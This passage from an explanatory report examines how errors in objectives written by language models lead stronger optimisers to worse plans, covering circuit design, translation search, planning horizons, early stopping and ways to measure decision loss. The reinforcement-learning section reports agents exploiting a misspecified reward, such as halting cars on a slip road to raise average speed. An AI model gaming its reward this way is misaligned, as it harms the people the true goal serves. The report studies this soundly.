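Both rows describe the same designs, chosen by the same rule from the same proposals. A fault in the search, or a general tendency of heavy optimisation to produce bad designs, would therefore affect both rows. The difference between them comes from how the cheap objective relates to the reference. In each row, more optimisation moves the regret towards its value at the cheap objective's optimum. That optimum is bad for growth but ideal for separation.

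This is strong evidence about the cause but weak evidence about how large the effect is elsewhere. It comes from one kind of circuit and one library of gates, and the references are built from measurements of single gates, not from laboratory tests of whole circuits. The study also kept the gates in a fixed order. When Flynn let the order vary for another circuit from the same library, the cheap optimum's regret for growth burden fell from 0.999 to 0.123.

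The broader results are mixed. Across 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference, the design that scored best on the low-compute simulator had an average regret of 0.369, and it was also the best design under the reference in only six. When the language models revised their earlier designs after seeing their scores from this simulator, average regret rose from 0.602 in the first round to 0.742 in the fifth. When they instead produced separate proposals and the best-scoring one was selected, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and barely changed for the larger Opus 4.5 (0.880 to 0.885). These last figures started high, so they had less room to rise.

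### Exact search in machine translation

Researchers saw stronger search produce worse results well before language models wrote formulations. Neural machine translation systems assign a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and a search program looks for the most probable one. The usual method, beam search, builds translations word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations.

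Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised an exact search in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one. They tested it on 2,169 English sentences and measured the German translations with BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

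| Search | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one partial version | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Keep ten | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The translation system gave the highest probability to an empty translation for more than half the sentences. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and the system had not learned to offset this advantage of short translations. Beam search worked because it usually failed to find the empty translation. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that BLEU peaked when the search kept ten partial translations and fell when it kept more, as the output became too short.

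The details support blaming the objective rather than exact search itself. When Stahlberg and Byrne banned translations shorter than a quarter of the original, exact search often chose ones between about a third and half of its length, much as Dantzig's computer replaced bran with molasses. They then tried two fuller repairs on about half of the test sentences, on which beam search scored 37.0 and unrepaired exact search scored 27.2. Requiring exact search to match the length of beam search's translation raised its score to 37.0. Dividing the model's score for each translation by the translation's length raised it to 36.4, compared with 36.3 for beam search with the same adjustment. With either repair, exact search was no worse than beam search, but it was hardly any better.

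### Looking further ahead with an inaccurate model

Planning over time gives another example. A planner often uses a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward *k* steps away count γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. A higher γ makes the planner look further ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied planners that must estimate the effects of their actions from limited data.

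They generated random problems, estimated each one from 2 to 20 samples of every action in every state, and planned with different values of γ. The user's discount factor was always 0.99. Looking further ahead, with a higher γ, always improved the plan when it was evaluated on the estimated model, but on the real problem it helped only up to a point and then made the plan worse. The best γ rose as the planner received more data.

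Jiang and colleagues also derived a limit on the loss that contains both effects. Let γ₀ be the user's discount factor, *R* the largest possible reward and *n* the number of samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ *R*(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2*R* / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2*SAP*/δ) / 2*n*].

Here *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, and *P* the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ if the actions had different effects. A policy specifies what to do in every state. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead than the user wants, and it is zero at γ = γ₀. The second is the loss from using an inaccurate model. This loss grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

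*P* links this result to the earlier model of choosing among *n* options. A planner that considers only immediate rewards normally has one possible best policy. As γ approaches 1, a problem with ten states and two actions can have at least 256 possible best policies, so there are many more ways for errors in the estimated model to make a poor policy look best.

The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With 20 samples, γ = 0.9 and γ₀ = 0.99, its limit on the loss is above 100*R*, which is more than any policy can lose.

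Later research kept the idea but changed how planners choose the horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets it separately for each state, according to how much error the model accumulates there. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner on four simulated control tasks and found that the best horizon for each was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's standard setting of six. These losses occur because prediction errors accumulate with each step.

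### Capable agents with the wrong reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine slightly wrong rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and a video game. They varied the agents' abilities, mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks.

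As the networks grew, they earned less true reward under five of the nine wrong rewards, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the motorway. Larger ones learned to stop those cars on the slip road so the more numerous cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

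The other four wrong rewards did not cause this harm. In the video game, one wrong reward encouraged a plane to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also earned them more points, and points were the true goal.

Not all of these comparisons involve a stronger optimiser in the strict sense. When the traffic agents could control acceleration more precisely, they achieved about the same wrong reward but a lower true reward. This result shows that new abilities can do harm without making agents better at optimising the wrong reward.

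Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the true and wrong rewards. Pairs with a very high correlation caused no harm, but some with a lower but still clearly positive correlation did. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar theoretical example, in which training towards a reward makes the outputs less acceptable even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability beforehand. A correlation measured on existing outputs may not hold for the high-scoring outputs that optimisation finds.

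Flynn found a similar but much smaller difference between language models. Opus 4.5 reached the proxy objective's exact optimum in 86% of runs, compared with 60% for Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5's average regret was also 0.053 higher (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.105).

### The conditions for harm

When a stronger solver replaces one plan with another,

change in true value = gain in extracted value − increase in overstatement,

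where overstatement is *h*, the extracted value minus the true value. Strength therefore does harm exactly when the overstatement grows by more than the extracted value does.

Some errors always meet this condition. The trader believed that each unit earned 10p, when it actually lost 10p. Every unit bought therefore adds 10p of extracted value and 20p of overstatement, so a solver that gets closer to the cap loses more. Other errors never meet the condition. If both of the baker's profits are 25% too high, a fifth of every gain in extracted value is overstatement and the rest is real, so a stronger solver always helps.

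For errors between these extremes, a stronger solver does harm only if the weaker solver stops at a plan that is better on the true objective. That is plausible if the search starts from a sensible plan and the error grows with distance from it. It is less plausible if the weaker solver's plan is poor on both objectives, like the bakery plan with no baking. An inexact search can also stop at a plan worse than the extracted optimum. In another of Flynn's tests, conventional search methods returned designs with between 0.79 and 3.25 times the regret of the cheap objective's own optimum.

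A stronger solver is most likely to do harm late in a search. While the optimality gap is larger than 2ε, the solver may find a gain too large to come from the error alone. Once the gap is smaller than 2ε, no remaining gain is certain to be real. In the bakery with undervalued bread, the gap before the last move was £20, well below the 2ε of £150.

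## Do heuristics and early stopping protect against a wrong objective?

A stronger solver is most likely to do harm late in a search, so stopping earlier can help if the search starts from a sensible plan and moves away from it gradually. Many solvers don't work that way, and even with those that do, early stopping limits good changes as well as bad ones.

### Slow movement in flat directions

Early stopping works best with *gradient ascent*. At each step, this method calculates how steeply the objective rises with each variable, multiplies each slope by a fixed *step size*, and adds the result to that variable.

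Suppose the search starts from the user's current plan, and let *z* be the change from that plan in one direction. Let *q* be the extracted coefficient in that direction and λ the curvature, so that the extracted objective changes by *qz* − λ*z*²/2. The full optimum is at *q*/λ. With step size *s*, each step covers a fraction *s*λ of the remaining distance, so after *k* steps

*z* = (*q*/λ) × [1 − (1 − *s*λ)ᵏ].

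Suppose the curvature is 0.01, the step size is 0.1, and the optimiser starts at the best plan. The true coefficient is then zero, but the language model writes 0.1, which puts the optimum of the extracted objective 10 units from the best plan. Each step covers a thousandth of the remaining distance, so after 50 steps the plan has moved about 0.49 units. Stopping there gives a decision loss of 0.0012, compared with 0.5 at the extracted objective's optimum.

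The next table keeps the coefficient error at 0.1 and changes the curvature.

| Curvature (λ) | Full optimum | Plan after 50 steps | Loss at the full optimum | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.395 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.488 | 0.5 | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.499 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Stopping after 50 steps prevents great damage where the curvature is low, because the error has too little time to take full effect. The error does take almost full effect where the curvature is high, but it does little damage there.

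Stopping early helps in the example of the two nearly identical assets. An investor who starts with everything in cash and takes 50 such steps ends with holdings of about 0.10 and 0.00, instead of 1.05 and −0.95. The investor then has the full position in the equal mixture, which is a good investment, but has made only 5% of the bad trade between the two assets. The decision loss falls from 0.010 to about 0.00002.

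### When the extracted coefficient is right

Now suppose the coefficient of 0.1 is correct. The plan 10 units away is then truly the best, and it is worth 0.5 more than the current plan. Fifty steps gain only 0.05 of this, so stopping there gives up about 0.45, nearly as much as the loss it avoided when the coefficient was wrong. The search follows the same path in both cases because it uses only the extracted objective.

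Whether stopping pays on average depends on how large the errors are compared with the true coefficients. Suppose both vary independently around zero, with variance *P* for the true coefficients and *E* for the errors. If the search covers a fraction φ of the distance to the full optimum, the average loss is

[φ²*E* + (1 − φ)²*P*] / 2λ.

The best fraction is *P*/(*P* + *E*), the weight that Smith and Winkler's shrinkage gives an estimate. Early stopping is therefore a rough form of shrinkage towards the current plan. In the example, φ is about 0.05, and stopping after 50 steps beats running to the end as long as *P* is less than about 1.1 times *E*. If the current plan is poor, the true coefficients are large and stopping early is a mistake.

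A penalty for moving away from the current plan has a similar effect. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved that when an optimiser fits a linear formula to noisy data in small enough steps, every plan along the way is the exact optimum of the original problem plus a penalty of *cz*²/2 in each direction. In the example, *c* is about 0.195 where the curvature is 0.01 but only 0.005 where the curvature is 1, so the implied penalty restrains the flat directions most.

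An ordinary penalty uses the same *c* in every direction. Ali and colleagues match it to early stopping by setting *c* to 1 divided by the product of the number of steps and the step size, which is 0.2 here. That gives a plan of 0.476 instead of 0.488. They prove that the average squared error of the fitted coefficients under early stopping is never more than 1.69 times the error under the matching penalty. When both methods use their best settings and the true coefficients have no preferred direction, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22 on average.

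The penalty can therefore do at least as well as early stopping in that setting, and other results also favour it. Stark and Steinberger (2025) found in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* that, in linear models with many coefficients, the best penalty can come close to the theoretical limit of accuracy, but early stopping can't, even at the best stopping point. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that stopping early doesn't help further once the penalty is at or above its best level.

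These studies concern random noise in data. Early stopping also limits the effect of a systematic error, such as the baker's missing cost of boxes, because any error changes the plan only gradually. But choosing when to stop still requires some idea of how large the errors are.

### What an interrupted solver returns

The protection comes from the path the search takes, which varies between algorithms. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) shows that even algorithms closely related to gradient ascent imply different penalties. The methods that solve linear and integer programs differ from gradient ascent much more.

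The *simplex method* moves from one vertex to the next. Suppose the baker has 100 oven hours and the language model has written £10.20 for cakes and £10 for bread. A common version starts from no baking, picks the variable with the largest coefficient, and raises it as far as the constraints allow. This gives all 100 hours to cakes in a single move, so stopping early leaves the baker with either no baking or the final plan.

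In the original bakery, with bread undervalued at £25, one route round the corners passed through the best plan just before the end. With the largest-coefficient rule, the method goes straight from no baking to eight batches of cakes, skipping the best plan.

*Interior-point methods* keep the plan inside the feasible set, away from its edges. One version takes the sum of the logarithms of the slack in each constraint, multiplies it by a weight, and adds it to the objective, then gradually reduces the weight to zero. The table shows the path for the 100 oven hours, with cakes again at £10.20.

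| Weight on the logarithms | Hours of bread | Hours of cakes | Unused hours | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 48 | 8 | £909 |
| 10 | 29 | 70 | 1 | £977 |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 0 | £980 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | £980 |

The early plans mix the two products, so they look cautious, but the earliest one leaves eight hours unused and earns £71 less than the wrong final plan. The middle of the feasible set also depends on the written constraints, so a plan there may be unworkable if a constraint was left out.

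An integer solver often stops when it has proved a small optimality gap, such as 1%. If the baker must use whole hours, any plan with an extracted profit of at least £1,009.80 qualifies. The all-bread plan doesn't. The decision loss among qualifying plans ranges from £9.80, for 51 hours of bread and 49 of cakes, to £29.80, for 99 hours of cakes and one unused hour. The exact optimum loses £20, so stopping early could help or hurt. For the firm choosing between warehouses that cost £500,000 and £503,000 a year, a solver that stops at 1% could return either town.

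*Local search* stays near its start because it makes one small change at a time. Suppose the original baker now makes six batches of bread and three of cakes, and the language model has left out the staff limit. At each step, the search can add a batch or swap one for another, and it always makes the most profitable change.

| Moves | Plan (bread, cakes) | Predicted profit | Staff hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
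| 0 | 6, 3 | £420 | 12 |
| 1 | 6, 4 | £480 | 14 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | £500 | 15 |
| 3 | 4, 6 | £520 | 16 |
| 4 | 3, 7 | £540 | 17 |

The search reaches the best workable plan after three moves, and the fourth move leads to a plan that needs an hour more than the baker has. The early plans are workable because the search starts from the baker's routine, which already fits the available staff time even though nobody wrote that limit down. A search that starts from a random plan lacks this advantage, and nothing in the formulation indicates that the search should stop after three moves.

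*OptArgus* and *NLData2Opt* test formulations but don't show how often early stopping would help in practice, because they vary the language model or the request, not the solver's strength. In Flynn's study of genetic circuits, where language models proposed the designs, less optimisation was better for growth but worse for the separation of outputs.

### Stigler's diet

A heuristic offers little protection if it comes very close to the optimum of the extracted objective. Dantzig recounts an early example. In 1945, the economist George Stigler published a study of the cheapest diet that would meet a person's nutritional needs. He knew no method for solving the problem exactly, so he devised a heuristic and found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

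In 1947, Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards used the same data to test the new simplex method. The problem had 77 unknowns and nine equations. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to find the optimum, which cost $39.69. Stigler's heuristic solution cost 24 cents more, a difference of 0.6%.

Both diets minimised only cost, so if that was the wrong objective, the heuristic optimised it almost as fully as the exact method did. Stigler noted that official low-cost diets cost about twice as much. The officials' reasons are unclear, but they may have been allowing for taste or variety. If so, the choice of objective mattered far more than the choice of solver, because Stigler's formulation left those out and neither method could account for them.

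The data were also too imprecise for a difference of 24 cents to mean much. Stigler reported that 100 grams of apple could contain from 2.0 to 20.8 units of vitamin C, depending on the variety.

### Equal weights

Some heuristics avoid errors in the estimated values by not using those values. Investors who follow the *1/N rule* divide their money equally among *N* assets. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 optimisation models on seven sets of market data, choosing each portfolio from past returns and measuring it on later ones. None of the 14 models was consistently better than the 1/N rule on return per unit of risk, value to a risk-averse investor, or the amount of trading required.

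The three also calculated that, with figures typical of American shares, ordinary mean-variance optimisation would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months.

*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of the paper, gives an example similar to the earlier one with two nearly identical assets, again with a correlation of 0.99. Each asset has a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%. If the investor estimates one return at 9%, the optimiser puts 635% of the money in that asset and −535% in the other. The portfolio's true expected return is still 8%, but its volatility rises from 20% to 26%.

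DeMiguel and colleagues intended equal weights as a benchmark and didn't recommend them as a strategy. They expected optimisation to outperform them when the data cover a long period, the true gain from optimising is large and there are few assets.

Allen, Lizieri and Satchell replied in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation* (*Financial Analysts Journal*, 2019) that investors with even modest forecasting skill should optimise. They measured skill by the correlation between forecast and actual returns. In their model, all else equal, each additional asset benefits the investor when the square of this correlation exceeds 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of past observations. With 120 months of data, the correlation must exceed 0.091. A correlation of that size would explain less than 1% of the variation in returns, but it is near the top of the 0 to 0.1 range they cite from earlier research.

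Allen and colleagues went further and calculated that, even without skill, optimisation would beat equal weights on all six of the data sets they took from the seven in the 2009 study. They traced the figure of 3,000 months to an assumption that the potential gain from optimising does not change as the number of assets grows, whereas in industry data they found that it rises. But they accept that equal weights may be better for an investor with no skill and little data. They also note that Markowitz, who introduced mean-variance optimisation, split his own retirement contributions equally between bonds and shares.

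Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), who work for an investment firm, challenged the reply in a comment, and Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2020) responded.

The same trade-off appears in the bakery with 100 oven hours. An equal split earns £990, which is always £10 less than the best plan. The solver's plan is the best plan if the language model ranks the two products correctly, and earns £20 less if it doesn't. On average, optimising earns more if the model gets the ranking right more than half the time. A baker would prefer the equal split only to avoid the risk of losing £20, or because they doubt the model is right that often.

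### Penalising departures from a default plan

Users who want a cautious plan can build that caution into the formulation instead of relying on a weak solver, for example by adding a penalty to the objective for every change from a plan they already trust.

For a linear objective, the size of this penalty can come with a guarantee. Suppose every extracted coefficient is within δ of the true one. Moving from the default plan *x*₀ to another plan *x* can then overstate the gain by at most δ times the movement between them. Let the solver maximise

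*g*(*x*) − δ × (movement from *x*₀).

The default plan scores *g*(*x*₀), so the solver picks another plan only if the extracted gain is at least as large as the greatest possible overstatement. The new plan is therefore never worse than the default under the true objective.

Suppose the baker now uses all 100 hours for bread and allows for errors of 40p an hour. Switching entirely to cakes would remove 100 hours from bread and add 100 to cakes, so the penalty would be 200 times 40p, or £80. The apparent gain is only £20, so the solver stays with bread. If cakes really earn £10.20 an hour, the baker misses a gain of £20 a week.

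Like a robust counterpart, this method fails when the error is larger than the user allowed for. If the language model writes £98 for cakes, the apparent gain is £8,800 and the penalty hardly matters.

### Settling for a good enough plan

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* for choosing an option that meets a target instead of looking for the best one. Taking the first plan that meets the target offers little protection against extraction errors, because overrated plans meet the target more easily than others.

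In a 2024 lecture, Ben-Haim proposes a stricter version as a response to the optimiser's curse. The decision-maker sets a target and chooses the option that could withstand the largest errors and still meet it. If an option's estimated value is *V* and the typical size of its error is *s*, its robustness against a target *G* is (*V* − *G*)/*s*, or zero if that is negative.

In the earlier shrinkage example, the language model estimated one market stall at £560 a week from a vague description, with a standard error of £40, and the other at £550 from last year's accounts, with a standard error of £20.

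| Weekly target | Robustness of the vaguely described stall | Robustness of the stall with accounts |
|---|---|---|
| £530 | 0.75 | 1 |
| £540 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £550 | 0.25 | 0 |
| £560 | 0 | 0 |

A baker who needs less than £540 should take the stall with accounts, although its estimate is lower. A baker who insists on the full £560 has no room for error. Ben-Haim also states that, under fairly general conditions, the most robust option is the most likely to meet the target, so the baker can find it without knowing any probabilities.

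The method still depends on judgements about the target and the sizes of the errors. If the language model is far too confident about one stall, the calculation will favour that stall.

### Asking for several different plans

Another approach is to have the solver produce several good plans and let the user choose. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, argued that public planning problems are typically complex and that a formulation misses some important issues. Many plans may score almost equally well on the written objective but differ drastically in what they would do, and some may be much better on the missing issues. Their method, called Hop, Skip and Jump, looks for plans that meet set targets on the written objectives and differ as much as possible from those already found. They tested it on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission and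 obtained very different maps with similar scores.

Energy planners use the same idea. Carnegie Mellon University describes two groups of plans for reaching net-zero emissions at close to the lowest cost. One has lower emissions from electricity and removes more carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the other uses more electricity and captures more carbon at its source. The university warns that unless the search for alternatives is thorough, the plans found may not be representative.

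In the bakery with 100 oven hours, the solver's first plan is all cakes, with a predicted profit of £1,020. The baker could then ask for the plan with the fewest hours of cakes that is still predicted to earn at least £1,000. That plan is all bread, which is actually the best plan.

This worked because the error was small. If the extracted value of every plan is within ε of its true value, the truly best plan scores within 2ε of the solver's plan, so a search with that tolerance can reach it. A large error would require a much larger tolerance. When the language model writes £400 instead of £40 for bread in the original bakery example, the predicted profit is £4,000 for the solver's plan but only £1,960 for the truly best plan, so no reasonable list of near-optimal plans would include the best one. Even a list that includes the best plan helps only if the user can recognise it.

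### Choosing plans that do well in two versions

A pipeline could have the language model write the formulation twice, then look for plans that are nearly optimal in both versions. *Robust optimization in the presence of uncertainty* (Buhmann, Mihalák and colleagues, 2013) developed this method for pairs of noisy measurements of the same problem. It requires no assumptions about how likely different errors are.

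Geissmann and Šrámek (2013), in *Counting small cuts in a graph*, explain the steps for problems that minimise a cost:

1. Choose a factor ρ, and list all plans that cost at most ρ times the minimum in each version.
2. Count the plans that are on both lists, and divide by the number that would be on both if the two versions were unrelated.
3. Repeat with other values of ρ, and keep the one with the highest ratio.
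4. Pick a plan at random from those on both lists.

If ρ is too small, the lists may have no plan in common, and if it is too large, their overlap is uninformative because they contain almost every plan. A low ratio at every ρ suggests that the two versions have too little in common to support a choice.

Geissmann and Šrámek tested the method on the problem of splitting a network in two by cutting links with the lowest total weight. They used two versions of a network to choose each cut, then measured the cut's weight on a third. In 858 tests with networks based on stock-market data, the combined weight of the method's cuts was 183% of the optimum, compared with 189% for cuts based on the average of the two versions. The improvement was small, and it nearly disappeared in the half of the tests where the first two versions were most alike (186.6% against 187.3%).

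The method also requires a list of all near-optimal plans. This is practical for network cuts, because few cuts are close to the minimum, but many other problems have too many near-optimal plans to list.

Suppose the language model writes £9.40 for an hour of cakes in one formulation and £10.20 in the other. Among plans that use all 100 hours, those within £20 of the best plan in both formulations spend at most 33 hours on cakes. Any of them would lose the baker less than £7, compared with £20 for the all-cakes plan. Averaging the two figures would work better here, because it gives the correct value, £9.80. Neither approach helps if the language model leaves the cost of boxes out of both formulations.

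## How is the cost of a formulation error measured?

The baker's losses are easy to calculate because the true profits and limits are known. Similarly, each problem used to test language models comes with a reference answer, and often with a *reference formulation*, a correct version that a person has written or checked. But most scores based on these references don't measure how much value a plan loses. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) lists 26 studies that compare the solution with the best known value and only one that calculates regret.

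The table gives scores for six faulty or altered versions of the original bakery problem, whose best plan earns £520. The last two versions start from a problem that also limits bread sales to eight batches, which doesn't change the best plan. All six programs run, so checking that the code runs doesn't distinguish them.

| Formulation | Reported optimum | Matches the reference value | True constraints present | Passes an equivalence check | Decision loss |
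|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits in pence | 52,000 | No | 4 of 4 | Yes | £0 |
| Both profits 25% too high | 650 | No | 4 of 4 | Yes | £0 |
| Bread at £25 | 480 | No | 4 of 4 | No | £40 |
| Bread at £52, cakes at £50 | 520 | Yes | 4 of 4 | No | £120 |
| No staff limit | 600 | No | 4 of 5 | No | £40 if the baker stops when staff time runs out |
| No limit on bread sales | 520 | Yes | 4 of 5 | Yes | £0 with these data |

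### Matching the optimal value

The most common test is to solve the extracted formulation and compare its optimal value with the reference value. The OptiMind team at Microsoft Research (Zhang and colleagues) allows a difference of about one millionth. The test needs only the reference value for each problem, so researchers can run it on thousands of outputs. It catches every error that changes the optimal value.

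But the optimal value is only the solver's prediction of what its plan will earn. Writing the profits in pence multiplies that prediction by 100 without changing the plan, so a perfect plan fails the test. Worse, a bad plan can pass. With bread at £52 and cakes at £50, the solver reports exactly £520 for a plan that really earns £400.

Coincidences like that should be rare when the numbers are less round. A faulty formulation is more likely to pass because the constraint it lacks happens to be inactive, such as the limit on bread sales. In the *OptArgus* panel, about one in eight outputs with the right value contained an error. Zhang and colleagues had experts inspect 30 matching outputs from their own model, and all 30 were correct, but a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

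### Comparing the parts

Refai and Ahmed score each part of a formulation separately. *Recall* is the share of the true constraints that the language model found, and *precision* is the share of its constraints that are true. They calculate both for the decision variables too. For constraints that appear in both versions, they insert 100 random plans and measure how much the results differ. They tested GPT-5 and two much smaller models on four standard problems, with six prompts each.

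These scores can reveal faults even when the optimal value is correct. In a problem about assigning aircraft to routes, one output contained only two of the four true constraints but still gave the right value. In a diet problem, GPT-5 once found only 40% of the constraints and also got the right value. The scores also show where to look for the fault, which a wrong optimal value doesn't.

Precision and recall don't measure how much an error worsens the plan. Recall is 4 out of 5 whether the baker's staff limit or the sales limit is left out, although only omitting the staff limit changes the plan. Harmless additions also lower precision. In a problem about packing a bag, Llama 3.1 often added a rule that quantities can't be negative, which the formulation already guaranteed, and its precision fell to 0.66. Measuring errors on random plans is also a poor method, because the loss depends on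 the errors at the best plan and at the plan the solver picks.

The study also reports an "optimality gap", which is the difference between the two reported optimal values divided by the correct one. This is different from the guarantee of the same name that solvers give. It also differs from decision loss, because it doesn't evaluate the solver's plan under the true objective. Inflating both of the baker's profits by 25% therefore gives a gap of 25% and a decision loss of zero, while the £52 and £50 error gives a gap of zero and a loss of £120.

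Refai and Ahmed conclude that numerical error in the constraints is the best predictor of this gap, with a correlation of 0.92. That figure depends on a single output, from Llama 3.1 on the aircraft assignment problem, which had a gap of 160. No other gap exceeded 1. Without that output, the correlation across their published results is about 0.18.

### Checking whether two formulations are equivalent

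Two correct formulations of the same problem may have few parts in common. One may use hours where the other uses minutes, or include a redundant constraint that speeds up the solver. *EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares their optimal plans. It calls an extracted formulation equivalent to the reference if some quickly computed mapping turns any optimal plan of the extracted formulation into an optimal plan of the reference.

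Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads both formulations and proposes a formula for each reference variable in terms of the extracted ones, such as "hours = minutes / 60".
2. A solver finds an optimal plan for the extracted formulation, and the formulas convert it.
3. A program checks that the converted plan satisfies the reference constraints and reaches the reference optimum.

The method tries this three times and accepts the formulation if any attempt succeeds. Apart from the conversion, the last step tests whether the plan is workable and has zero decision loss. With the obvious mapping, it accepts the bakery formulation with profits in pence and rejects the one with bread at £52.

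Zhai and colleagues tested value matching and EquivaMap on problems from a public collection, which they altered in ways that either preserved or destroyed equivalence. Value matching wrongly rejected all 193 pairs that differed only in their units. It wrongly accepted all 229 pairs of unrelated problems whose objectives the researchers had replaced with zero, because both optimal values were then zero. EquivaMap classified every pair correctly, but the alterations were tidy and deliberate, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on messier output from language models.

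The researchers deleted constraints in some tests, but only active ones. A formulation missing an inactive constraint, such as the limit on bread sales, would normally pass, since the check uses one set of data. The check also gives only a pass or a fail, so an error that costs the baker £1 fails just like one that costs £120.

A less obvious weakness is the freedom to choose the mapping. With bread at £25, the solver recommends eight batches of cakes. A mapping that sets bread to half that number and cakes to three quarters of it gives four batches of bread and six of cakes, which is the true optimum, so the wrong formulation would pass. The method relies on GPT-4 to propose mappings that are consistent with what the variables mean. Zhai and colleagues restrict their definition to problems that are hard to solve, because for an easy problem such as the bakery, a mapping could calculate the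 right answer without using the extracted plan.

### A protocol for decision loss

Measuring the loss directly takes more work than matching a value, but every step is routine once a reference formulation exists.

1. Solve the extracted problem and keep the plan *y*, along with its predicted value *g*(*y*).
2. Convert the plan into the variables and units of the reference formulation.
3. Check the plan against every true constraint, with a small tolerance for rounding.
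4. Calculate its true value, *f*(*y*).
5. Solve the reference problem to find the best true value, *f*(*x*\*).
6. Subtract to get the decision loss, *f*(*x*\*) − *f*(*y*), and divide it by a suitable scale.
7. Repeat with other data.

The same calculation also gives the disappointment. If the reference problem is too hard to solve exactly, the solver's best plan and proven bound give a range for the loss.

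Step 6 usually divides the loss by the best true value. Putting bread at £25 costs the baker £40 out of £520, or 7.7%. But this percentage changes if somebody adds a fixed amount to the objective. If the bakery pays £480 a day in rent and the objective subtracts it, the best plan earns £40, and the same £40 loss is 100%. For the trader whose best plan was to buy nothing, the percentage is undefined because the best value is zero. Dividing by the difference between the values of the best and worst feasible plans avoids both problems. The worst bakery plan is to bake nothing, so the loss is 7.7% with or without the rent. However, an extremely bad worst plan makes every other loss look tiny. Reporting the loss in pounds as well lets readers judge its size.

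Step 7 exposes the missing limit on bread sales. When cakes earn £60 a batch, the omission costs nothing, so a single test at that profit would give the formulation a perfect score. When they earn £30, the solver chooses ten batches of bread, of which the baker can sell only eight, for £320. The best workable plan, eight batches of bread and two of cakes, earns £380. If the profit on a batch of cakes varies evenly between £30 and £80 from day to day, the formulation fails on a fifth of the days and loses an average of £70 on each of them, or £14 a day overall.

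The new data should go into the same formulation. If the language model generates a new formulation from the request each time, the results mix the loss caused by a mistake with the chance of making it.

### Plans that break a true constraint

The measured loss from an unworkable plan depends heavily on the scoring rule. Without the staff limit, the solver recommends ten batches of cakes, which need four more staff hours than are available. The table compares the results of scoring this plan under several rules.

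| What happens to the plan | True profit | Loss as a share of £520 |
|---|---|---|
| The test treats it as a total failure | None | 100% |
| Staff work four extra hours at £35 each | £460 | 11.5% |
| The baker stops when the staff time runs out | £480 | 7.7% |
| The baker switches to the best workable plan in time | £520 | 0% |
| Staff work four extra hours at £15 each | £540 | −3.8% |

Counting every unworkable plan as a total failure is simple and needs no further assumptions. It suits limits that nobody may break, such as a safety level in a chemical tank. But it gives a plan that overruns by 20 minutes the same score as one that needs twice the available staff.

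The alternative is to repair the plan and add a penalty for the repair. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) does this for statistical models that predict the numbers in a problem. One example is choosing items to pack when their weights are uncertain, so the chosen items may turn out too heavy. The paper's measure, *post-hoc regret*, is the cost of the repaired plan minus the cost of the best plan, plus a penalty for the repair. The paper also sets a fixed cost, or a default plan, for cases where the solver returns nothing.

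A repair that restores every constraint can't beat the best workable plan, so the loss is never negative. If a test keeps the unworkable plan and only charges for the violation, the loss can be negative. In the bakery, each extra staff hour is worth £20, so any charge below £20 an hour makes the unworkable plan look better than the best workable one. If staff will work extra hours for £15 an hour, the 16-hour limit is not a firm constraint, and the reference formulation should include overtime.

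### Ties

When several plans tie for best on the extracted objective, the measured loss depends on which one the solver returns. In the bakery with 100 oven hours, if the language model writes £10 instead of £9.80 for an hour of baking cakes, the loss can be anything from £0 to £20.

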